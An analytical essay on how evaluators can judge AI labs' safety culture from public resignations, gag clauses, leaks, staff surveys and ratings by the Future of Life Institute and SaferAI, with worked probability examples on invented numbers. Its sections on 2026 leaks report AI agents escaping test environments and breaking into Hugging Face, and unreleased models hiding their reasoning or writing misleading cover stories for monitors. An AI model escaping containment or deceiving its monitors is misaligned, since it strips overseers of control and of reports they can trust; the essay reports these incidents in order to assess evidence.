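No one has measured how often employees of AI labs resign publicly over safety at labs with good and poor safety cultures, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that in any given year at least one person does so at 60% of labs with a poor culture and 30% of labs with a good one. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a resignation doubles the odds that the culture is poor. An evaluator who began with even odds would raise the chance of a poor culture to 67%, and one who began at 25% would raise it to 40%. If nobody resigns that year, the ratio is 40/70, or 0.57, and the evaluator who began with even odds would lower the chance to 36%.

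Now suppose that poor labs make departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements, which cut their 60% to 35%.

| Invented case, starting from even odds | Ratio for a resignation | Chance of a poor culture after a resignation | Ratio for silence | Chance of a poor culture after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gag clauses | 2.00 | 67% | 0.57 | 36% |
| Gag clauses at poor labs | 1.17 | 54% | 0.93 | 48% |

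With gag clauses, a resignation barely changes the odds, and a year of silence is almost worthless as evidence.

The result depends on which labs use the clauses. If good labs also used them and lost the same share of public resignations, their 30% would fall to 17.5%. A public resignation would still double the odds, but there would be fewer of them. The Glassdoor evidence suggests that gag clauses protect bad employers more, since ratings fell mainly at low-rated companies once the laws limited the clauses. An evaluator should therefore ask to see a lab's exit agreements before drawing conclusions from its former staff's silence.

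Whether a warning sign of fraud justifies an investigation depends on how common fraud is. In Zhou and Makridis's model with employee ratings, the riskiest quarter of company-years contained about 85% of the misconduct cases and therefore about 25% of the others. Being in that quarter multiplies the odds of misconduct by about 3.4. If one company in a thousand faces fraud enforcement in a year, that raises the chance from 0.1% to only about 0.3%. If 10% of companies are committing fraud, as Dyck and colleagues estimate, and the ratio also holds for undetected fraud, the chance rises from 10% to 27%.

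### Larger labs have more resignations

A large company will have more public resignations than a small one even if its culture is no worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every employee has a 0.05% chance per year of leaving publicly over safety. If employees decide independently, the chance of at least one such exit from a company with $n$ employees is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^n$$

If each employee has a 1 in 2,000 chance of resigning over safety in a given year, the chance of at least one such resignation is 92% at a company of 5,000 and 22% at a company of 500. A journalist who lists the companies with a safety resignation this year will therefore list mostly large ones.

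Evaluators can divide the number of publicized exits by headcount to compare labs, but company size also changes what a single exit indicates. Suppose that 0.05% of employees leave this way each year at labs with a good safety culture, and 0.1% at labs with a poor one. A lab of 500 would then average 0.25 exits a year with a good culture and 0.5 with a poor one, so exactly one exit in a year is about 1.6 times as likely under a poor culture. At a lab of 5,000, the averages are 2.5 and 5, and exactly one exit is about six times as likely under a good culture. A single exit in a year is therefore weak evidence of a poor culture at the small lab and stronger evidence of a good culture at the large one.

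Colleagues often leave together after one bad decision, but the calculation treats employees as independent. It therefore overstates the evidence from several exits in one month, as well as the reassurance from a quiet year at a large lab. Headcount is also a crude measure of who could resign over safety. At a lab with 4,000 sales and support staff, the evaluator should count only the people close enough to the models to know about a problem.

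### Why repeated leaks count once

An evaluator can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a former employee gives the same account to a newspaper, a podcast and a parliamentary committee, and the first account has a likelihood ratio of 2. Treating the three accounts as independent would multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. But once the person has decided to speak, they would probably repeat the account whether the lab's culture was good or bad. The second and third accounts therefore each have a ratio of about 1, and the total stays at about 2. It rises only if a later account adds something new, such as a document that others can check.

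News coverage often has fewer sources than it appears to, because five outlets may quote the same unnamed person. Dyck and colleagues faced this problem when they worked out who had exposed each fraud in their study. The press called Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, the company's whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporting had started the scandal earlier. An evaluator of an AI lab should likewise trace each claim back, and record the original source and what that person was in a position to see.

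A second person who speaks up usually adds some evidence, but less than an independent source would. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after one researcher resigns publicly, a colleague follows 80% of the time at poor labs and 60% of the time at good ones, because friends encourage each other in both. The second resignation then has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, so the two together multiply the odds that the lab is poor by about 2.7, rather than by 4 as they would if they were independent. A third person from another team who described the same shortened test, without ever having spoken to either of them, would add more evidence than the colleague.

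## What employees of AI labs have said

Most public warnings from inside AI labs concern OpenAI. Its employees have resigned in protest, signed an open letter, shown internal emails to reporters and given anonymous interviews. OpenAI has dismissed some employees for alleged leaks. Employees of Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have spoken out less often, and staff at most other developers have hardly spoken out at all.

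### Exit terms and an open letter

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also barred them from disclosing that it existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with similar terms that carried his signature. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and it released the people who had signed them.

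Until May 2024, OpenAI's departing employees risked losing their vested equity if they didn't sign a non-disparagement agreement, so their silence was very weak evidence that they had no concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, was one of the few who refused to sign. He expected this to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal makes it hard to argue that he spoke out for money, though it doesn't prove that he was right about OpenAI.

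In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, two had worked at Google DeepMind, and six stayed anonymous. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress concerns about risk, to set up an anonymous channel for reporting them to the board, regulators and an independent body, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

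OpenAI responded to the whistleblowers' letter by saying that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and had created an anonymous hotline, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Platformer expected readers to interpret the letter according to what they already believed about AI risk. This criticism is reasonable because the letter described no particular incident. But the signatories were asking for a way to report incidents without breaking their contracts, so the lack of specifics is weak evidence that they had nothing to report.

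### Departures in 2024

Jan Leike, who resigned as co-head of OpenAI's superalignment team in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August, Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk".

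Ordinary turnover would rarely produce such a loss. If each of the 30 had an independent 20% chance of leaving within a year, the probability of 14 or more leaving would be about 0.09%. If each had a 30% chance, it would be 4%. Large losses are more likely than this when colleagues leave together, but something specific to this group was probably driving people out.

OpenAI had no official list of AGI safety staff, so Kokotajlo's count of 30 depends on whom he included. He said the exits were uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up", but he could not speak to everyone's reasons. Co-founder John Schulman, whom Goldman names among the departures, moved to Anthropic and wrote that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Some of the superalignment team's remaining members had moved to other OpenAI teams, where they could do similar work.

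The Obsolete Newsletter reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and that the company disbanded his team. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He said he wanted more freedom to publish, and was later first author of the proposal for independent audits cited earlier. His exit is evidence that he thought the whole industry was unprepared, but only weak evidence that OpenAI was worse than its rivals.

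### Resignations in 2026

*The Safety Exodus* quotes two researchers who resigned publicly within days of each other in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote in a letter that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other crises. He said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape its pricing and early safety policies, objected in the *New York Times* to advertising in ChatGPT. She warned that it could manipulate users in ways nobody yet had the tools to understand. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence the chatbot's answers.

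The blog Future Humanism concedes that Sharma's letter invites scepticism, but argues that the other events of that week make his warning more likely to be true. That inference is weak, because a complaint about advertising at OpenAI cannot confirm a general remark about values at Anthropic. An evaluator can investigate Hitzig's claim by testing whether advertisements change ChatGPT's answers, but Sharma's letter would become useful only if he named a decision that was wrong.

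In the same week, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) calls it the second dedicated safety team OpenAI had dissolved in under two years. It would be the third if Brundage's team were included. An evaluator who counts closures has to decide what makes a team a safety team, and should find out whether each closed team's work continued elsewhere.

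In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit and said the companies were "gambling with our lives". On 3 October *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. Robinson had led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Outsiders rely heavily on such documents to judge OpenAI, so it matters that the person in charge of them thought the company's "culture is broken".

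Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays the argument of Robinson's essay from TechCrunch. OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough backup and planning that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also wrote that he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe, and that he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had the chance to consider big changes.

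OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company shelved the launch of its Astra model that week because the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests. This contradicts any claim that OpenAI always puts launches first, but one shelved launch does not refute a complaint covering three and a half years, and it came after a summer of scandal.

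Robinson's remark about experience is the easiest part of the essay to check. An auditor with access to staff records could count the people who have worked in aviation, nuclear or financial safety and see which decisions they take part in. It would also be informative if OpenAI employed twenty such people and its head of safety reports had never met one.

### The dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed the three mishandled information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers".

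Outsiders cannot yet tell which description is right. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that news reports had not established what the information was, who received it or whether it concerned a safety problem. The researchers had made no public statement by 3 October. Joshua Achiam, who left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the type of information was crucial to judging such a severe step.

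The timing of the dismissals could suggest retaliation. Only two days before the news broke, a *New York Times* article had described how OpenAI's leaders disregarded staff who raised security concerns. But any company would dismiss someone who gave away valuable secrets, and OpenAI had fired two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024. An auditor could compare how OpenAI treated the three with how it treated people outside the safety team who mishandled equally sensitive material. If a salesperson was only reprimanded for a similar breach, retaliation would be much more plausible.

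Bot Mutiny notes that in September one of the researchers whom the *Journal* named had publicly welcomed being free to say that much of OpenAI's conduct made him unhappy. The company evidently tolerated some public criticism. Staff may now be unsure how much it allows, which would make their future silence harder to interpret.

### Leaked warnings

The most specific warning on record came from two OpenAI employees in emails to top executives, months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the two worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces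 the article's opening, in which the employees also say that the company introduced no further security protocols.

This exchange is close to a textbook case of safety culture, because a safety concern conflicted with a deadline and the deadline took priority. The reporters saw the messages, so the evidence does not depend only on memory. OpenAI's technical report on the breach, published in August, also supports part of the story. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

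But reporters went looking for warnings after the breach. Executives at a large company receive many, and outsiders don't know how many others they acted on, or how many they ignored without harm. An auditor would need all the warnings from that period.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* article, includes a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the company takes every safety report seriously and acts immediately when outside researchers report flaws. But independent researchers told the *Times* that they had found flaws that exposed employees' internal messages, source code and users' chats, and that OpenAI had at first dismissed their reports. The two sides could settle this by publishing the date of each report and reply.

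*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous sources who told Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

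OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and mentioned a delay to pretraining. Six days later, Amodei announced the six-week delay.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but very few compared with the thousands of people the two companies employ. Some of the sources worked outside both companies, and people who worry about safety are more likely to talk to a reporter about it. The article is good evidence of a serious dispute, but it cannot show what proportion of staff are on each side. It also suggests that the October dismissals had not stopped people from talking, although Axios does not say how many of its sources worked at OpenAI.

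The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, has summarised 16 anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026. OpenAI accounts for six and xAI for five. Several contain checkable numbers. One source said xAI had two or three safety staff for most of 2025, and another said a lab had shortened safety evaluations of flagship models from months to days. AIWI also reports that xAI filed no reports in 2024 with the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, which publishes how many it receives from each company.

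AIWI did not ask the companies for their side. It also started from cases that were already public, so journalists' interest in OpenAI affects the count. This selection also undermines its finding that all six of its cases with named whistleblowers had an impact on the company, because a complaint that achieved nothing and attracted no press would have been much less likely to be included.

### Asking staff systematically

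Two projects have sought the views of employees who do not approach journalists. The first was part of a report on AI and national security that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI. Perrigo (2024) writes in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* that Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person described a "lax approach to safety" at their lab. Another feared that their lab could not contain an AGI, even though it expected to build one soon. Many technical staff privately judged their lab's security too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing its models. The four companies did not immediately comment.

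The report protected its sources by not naming them or their labs. They probably would not have spoken as candidly otherwise, since many feared that going public would make them lose their influence over later decisions. But without those names, an evaluator cannot attribute any complaint to a particular company. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the report, said that the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most worried. This may be because of what they know, or because people who were already worried chose that work.

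AIWI's anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, covers Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover which concerns people might raise, what stops them, how their lab evaluates concerns and which channels exist for raising them. The core part takes five minutes and the optional extension takes ten.

An anonymous survey has to keep out impostors without identifying anyone. AIWI describes four checks:

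- It recruits through particular routes, which give a first indication of where a respondent works.
- It looks for suspicious patterns in how people move through and complete the survey.
- It asks trivial questions that only someone inside such an organisation should be able to answer.
- It removes sets of answers that contradict each other.

These checks should stop casual outsiders and simple bots. They are less effective against someone who recently left a lab, or an employee of one lab who claims to work at another. The second check also uses metadata about how people complete the survey, which seems to conflict with AIWI's promise of "no metadata collection". A nervous researcher who notices this might abandon the survey.

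AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies, which removes an obvious motive for lying to help or hurt an employer. A ranking would probably be meaningless anyway, because every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works. Suppose 60 people took part, ten from each lab, and five of the ten at one lab said they feared retaliation. Even if those ten were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that lab would run from about 19% to 81%. The sample would not be random, because people with a grievance have more reason to answer a whistleblowing charity.

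AIWI has promised a report, but its survey page had no results in June 2026. When AIWI publishes them, the number of respondents per lab and how it recruited them will matter more than the headline percentages.

### Which warnings came before a failure

The agent break-ins of 2026 are the clearest documented failure against which to test these signals.

| Signal | What someone could check | Timing |
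|---|---|---|
| Gladstone interviews, March 2024 | Very little, because no lab is named | Two years before the break-ins |
| Leike's resignation, May 2024 | Whether his team got the compute OpenAI had promised | Two years before |
| Sharma's letter, February 2026 | No specific claim | Months before |
| Hitzig's essay, February 2026 | Whether advertisements change ChatGPT's answers | Months before, on another subject |
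| Emails to OpenAI's executives | How OpenAI monitored its models in tests | Months before, but public ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach |
| Robinson's essay, October 2026 | Whether OpenAI employs people from high-hazard industries | After |
| Axios interviews, November 2026 | Whether unreleased models hide their reasoning | After, with a warning about later models |

The warning that best matched the failure became public too late to help anyone outside. The earlier public warnings were mostly too general. Models did later escape from test environments, as the Gladstone interviewee who worried about containment had feared. This was a useful warning about the industry, but it didn't help distinguish one lab from another, because all four labs that Perrigo names have since disclosed incidents of this kind.

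OpenAI has had the most public dissent and, according to 杨's summary, the most incidents. An evaluator would expect this if dissent reflects safety culture. However, reporters scrutinise OpenAI more than its competitors, which could raise both numbers, and incident counts depend on how hard each lab looks for them. Google and Meta also had break-ins, without a comparable series of resignations beforehand.

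Several of the signals also come from Kokotajlo, who refused the exit terms, helped lead the open letter, supplied the estimate of departures and commented on the 2026 emails for the *Times*. He now runs the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group. An evaluator should treat these signals as one well-informed critic's view, plus any details that others can confirm, such as the text of the exit agreement. Kokotajlo also told the *Times* that other AI companies were not much better, so he does not present his criticism of OpenAI as evidence that its rivals are safe.

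### Other reasons to leave

Some people leave because they disagree with a strategy that their employer is following carefully. Coxon objected to the race itself towards AI that improves itself, and had worked at two of the companies in it. Even if the criticism were entirely right, the resignation would be weak evidence about Anthropic's safety culture, because no lab pursuing that goal would have satisfied Coxon. Many prominent AI researchers take the opposite view. Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who thought the danger was overhyped. A lab could lose safety staff simply because its managers share that view, and an evaluator who thinks the danger is real would still want to know if that was why they left.

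Employees may also leave a lab because they have a better offer. Leike and Schulman both went from OpenAI to Anthropic, a competitor that presents itself as more careful. Their moves suggest that they preferred Anthropic, but a safety researcher could prefer it for the colleagues, the pay or a more senior role. Schulman left Anthropic within months. A resignation is stronger evidence when the person has no job to go to or gives up shares.

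Critics of Robinson brought up money in a less friendly way. 爱范儿 quotes one who wanted everyone leaving an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they owned and had sold. Wealth can explain why someone feels free to speak, but it doesn't make what they say false, and people with savings may be the only ones who can risk being honest. Share sales are a bigger problem for anyone who counts departures to judge safety culture. Staff at newly listed companies usually have to wait up to six months before selling, so Anthropic's recent stock-market debut could cause a wave of exits in 2027 regardless of its safety culture.

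Rapid growth also makes turnover look worse. Robinson wrote that three and a half years made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, but if a company grows tenfold in that time and nobody leaves, only a tenth of its staff will have been there that long. Departures can also come from general upheaval, which affects commercial roles too. *OpenAI's Executive Exodus and the Organizational Cost of Safety Culture Failure* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that OpenAI had lost twelve executives in 2026, and treats this as a sign of cultural failure. The two it names, Brad Lightcap and Fidji Simo, ran business operations and products. If product managers are leaving as fast as safety researchers, safety is probably not the main reason.

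An exit interview by someone outside the company could help distinguish between many of these explanations. It should cover what the person objected to, whether they raised it internally, what happened next, and what they gained or lost by leaving.

### Labs with no public dissent

None of the named resignations, letters or leaks described here came from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or the French company Mistral, and AIWI does not invite their staff to take its survey. A reader who ranked labs from fewest public complaints to most would put these companies at the top.

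Suppose ten employees at each of two labs have a serious safety concern in a given year. Each has a 30% chance of going public at the open lab and a 1% chance at the closed lab. The open lab will have three public complaints on average, and the closed lab will have none 90% of the time. If the closed lab had 100 worried employees, it would still have no complaints 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). A year without complaints from the closed lab is therefore only weak evidence that it has ten worried employees rather than 100.

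The reasons for silence differ between labs. An employee who criticised a Chinese lab to a foreign reporter would probably risk more than losing their job. Mistral is much smaller than OpenAI, so it should have fewer public resignations even if its safety culture were the same. European staff can also report breaches of the EU's AI Act confidentially to the European Commission, which leaves no public record. The American press, which published most of the disclosures above, has fewer contacts at these companies than at American ones.

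Openness can also make dissent less risky. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He was quoting an essay in which his chief executive called for a slower pace. The post is strong evidence of what a well-placed expert believes about the technology, but Hubinger was hardly defying the company. An equally blunt post by a senior researcher at a lab whose leaders want to speed up would reveal more about that lab, because the researcher would be taking a greater risk.

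If a lab's employees have not spoken publicly about safety, an evaluator should mark the lab as unknown. To interpret the silence, the evaluator should ask the lab for its exit agreements, the number of concerns that staff raised internally, and permission to contact former employees. A lab that refuses all three requests should not get a better mark than OpenAI for having fewer critics among its staff.

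## Ratings of AI labs built from public documents

AI labs publish policies, test results and blog posts even when their employees never speak to reporters, and several organisations use this material to rate them. Raters don't need an invitation from a company, so they can cover DeepSeek as well as OpenAI and repeat the rating every few months. Two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, publish ratings that include items on culture.

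### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They drew on company documents, safety benchmarks and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. xAI had answered the previous survey but not this one.

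Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each expert read the evidence for the domains closest to their field and gave every company one letter grade per domain. The institute described what each letter should mean but set no weights for the indicators, so one grader could base a governance grade mainly on a company's legal structure and another on how it treats whistleblowers. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

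| Company | Overall score | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | 0.5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.5 |

Very little of the overall score concerns culture. "Reporting culture" is one of four indicators in the governance domain, so it would make up about 4% of the total if a grader weighted all four equally. The institute concedes that its focus on documentable practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It also cannot check companies' official reports, so it has to assume they are true.

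### The indicator on reporting culture

For this indicator, the institute asks whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear and expect someone to act on them. It looks for six kinds of evidence:

- documented whistleblowing cases;
- the use and enforcement of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements;
- signs that leaders encourage or discourage dissent;
- third-party evidence of psychological safety, meaning that staff feel able to speak up;
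- leaks of safety information;
- departures linked to how the company governs safety.

Evidence from the past 24 months should count twice as much as older evidence, so that companies benefit from reforms. Best practice includes at least one anonymised staff survey in which 70% or more agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible case of retaliation over the same period.

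None of the institute's nine company entries cites such a survey result. A lab could produce one in a week, and the question is a good one, but a lab could easily reach 70% of all staff while the people who matter most are afraid. A lab of 400 people would need 280 to agree. It would still pass if all 40 members of its safety team disagreed, as long as 78% of the other 360 agreed. A published figure would need a breakdown by department, provided each department was large enough to keep answers anonymous.

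Without surveys, the graders had to rely on lawsuits and press reports, many of which have little to do with AI safety. Google's entry includes a sales employee's allegation that the company retaliated after she reported a manager's sexual boasting to clients. A London tribunal judge dismissed all three of her claims. Alibaba's entry describes how the company fired a woman in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. That is serious evidence about how Alibaba treated a complaint, but it is five years old and does not concern its AI researchers. OpenAI's most recent case is ambiguous. In January 2026 the company fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason.

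The institute found no reported incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some graders thought there was not much to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation was known. All three companies got an F for governance. The grade fairly reflects what they publish, but the scale has no mark for "unknown". The institute also treats a low number of leaks as a good sign, although fear can also stop people from leaking.

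### Scoring the whistleblowing policies

The whistleblowing policies get a more systematic treatment. The institute's staff scored each one from 0 to 10 on 29 items, which they took mostly from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. They gave 0 wherever they had no information. The four best-documented companies scored as follows:

| Group of items | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
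|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Governance and quality of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

The differences between the top three scores are not meaningful. The overall score is an average of the five group scores, although one group has eight items and another has four. If every item counted equally, Google and Anthropic would both get 5.9 and OpenAI 5.8. Google's score also depends on details it supplied in a survey, because it has not published its policy.

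The most useful result is that every company scored 0 for regularly measuring how its reporting system performs, for having the system independently certified, and for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation ends. The performance measures include the outcomes of reports, the share that are anonymous, cases of retaliation and the satisfaction of the people who reported. Some companies may do these things privately, but outsiders have no figures from any of them.

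Evaluators need these figures most, since a well-written policy doesn't help if staff distrust it. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, which launched a campaign in the summer of 2025, reports that many insiders AIWI interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using it, rather than dismissal. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and they are unlikely to be typical. But the first person's remark shows that a company could score 10 for an accessible policy even if some employees are uncomfortable asking about it.

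### Meta's policy and Meta's conduct

Meta got full marks for confidentiality, for banning retaliation and for protecting people who report in good faith. It has also gone to arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, who wrote the memoir *Careless People*. Meta argued that she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her lawyer says he cannot promote the book either.

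Meta argues that she signed the agreement voluntarily and so must abide by it, according to the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition. This does not strictly contradict having a whistleblowing policy, because such a policy protects people who report through approved channels, and a memoir is not such a report. But an engineer at Meta deciding whether to speak publicly about a dangerous model will probably pay more attention to the $50,000 than to the policy.

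This problem is not visible in the overall policy score of 4.7, but it is visible in one of the 29 items. Meta got 0 for stating that non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing, while Anthropic and Google got 9 and OpenAI got 7. Meta was already enforcing the agreement when the institute scored its policy, so the 0 was not a prediction, but it does suggest that an evaluator should look at the gaps in a policy before the total score. The expert graders also lowered Meta's governance grade because of its conduct, which a fixed formula applied to the policy could not have done.

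### How a document can score on culture

SaferAI's rating, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, covers 12 companies but only one kind of document. Its researchers scored each safety framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, the median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. Three of the criteria concern culture:

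| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up | Culture overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
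| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

A document can only contain statements of values and promises to act, and SaferAI gives points for both, though neither shows how people behave when a deadline approaches. xAI got 50% for tone from the top partly because it wrote in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security". It also got 50% for risk culture because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI. NVIDIA scored higher on risk culture because it described regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk.

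SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. They argue that companies should document their safety practices publicly, so a low score is a legitimate criticism even of a company with good private practices. That standard is reasonable for judging a framework, but "risk culture" is a misleading name for the resulting score.

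The promises are more valuable than the statements of values because someone can check them. Anthropic got 90% for speaking up partly because it promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. An evaluator could check whether it kept that promise by reading the agreements of ten people who left last year, but there is no comparable test for a claim that a company "seriously considers" something.

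Companies that know the criteria can also write their frameworks to meet them. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, and then scored it, placing G42 third overall. The paper discloses SaferAI's involvement, and the framework may be better because experts worked on it. But a high score then shows that G42 took SaferAI's advice about the text, which is weak evidence about its culture.

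### Whether the ratings agree

Five companies appear in both ratings. The Future of Life Institute publishes no separate grade for reporting culture, so its governance grade is the closest match for SaferAI's culture score. Ranks are in brackets.

| Company | SaferAI overall | Institute overall | SaferAI culture | Institute governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1) | 2.66 (1) | 63% (1) | B (1) |
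| OpenAI | 33% (2) | 2.28 (2) | 20% (3) | C (2) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4) | 2.01 (3) | 12% (4) | C− (3) |
| Meta | 21% (3) | 1.32 (4) | 3% (5) | D+ (4) |
| xAI | 16% (5) | 0.65 (5) | 58% (2) | F (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. If $d$ is the difference between a company's two ranks and $n$ is the number of companies, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

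For the overall scores, only Google DeepMind and Meta swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Two random rankings of five companies would agree at least this well about 4% of the time. Between culture and governance, the squared rank differences add up to 12 and the correlation is only 0.4. Random rankings would agree at least this well about a quarter of the time.

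xAI accounts for the whole disagreement about culture. Without it, the other four companies are in the same order on both lists. SaferAI gave xAI credit for what it had written, while the institute's graders failed it on governance, and the institute reports no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. Anyone who wants to know about conduct should trust the second judgement more.

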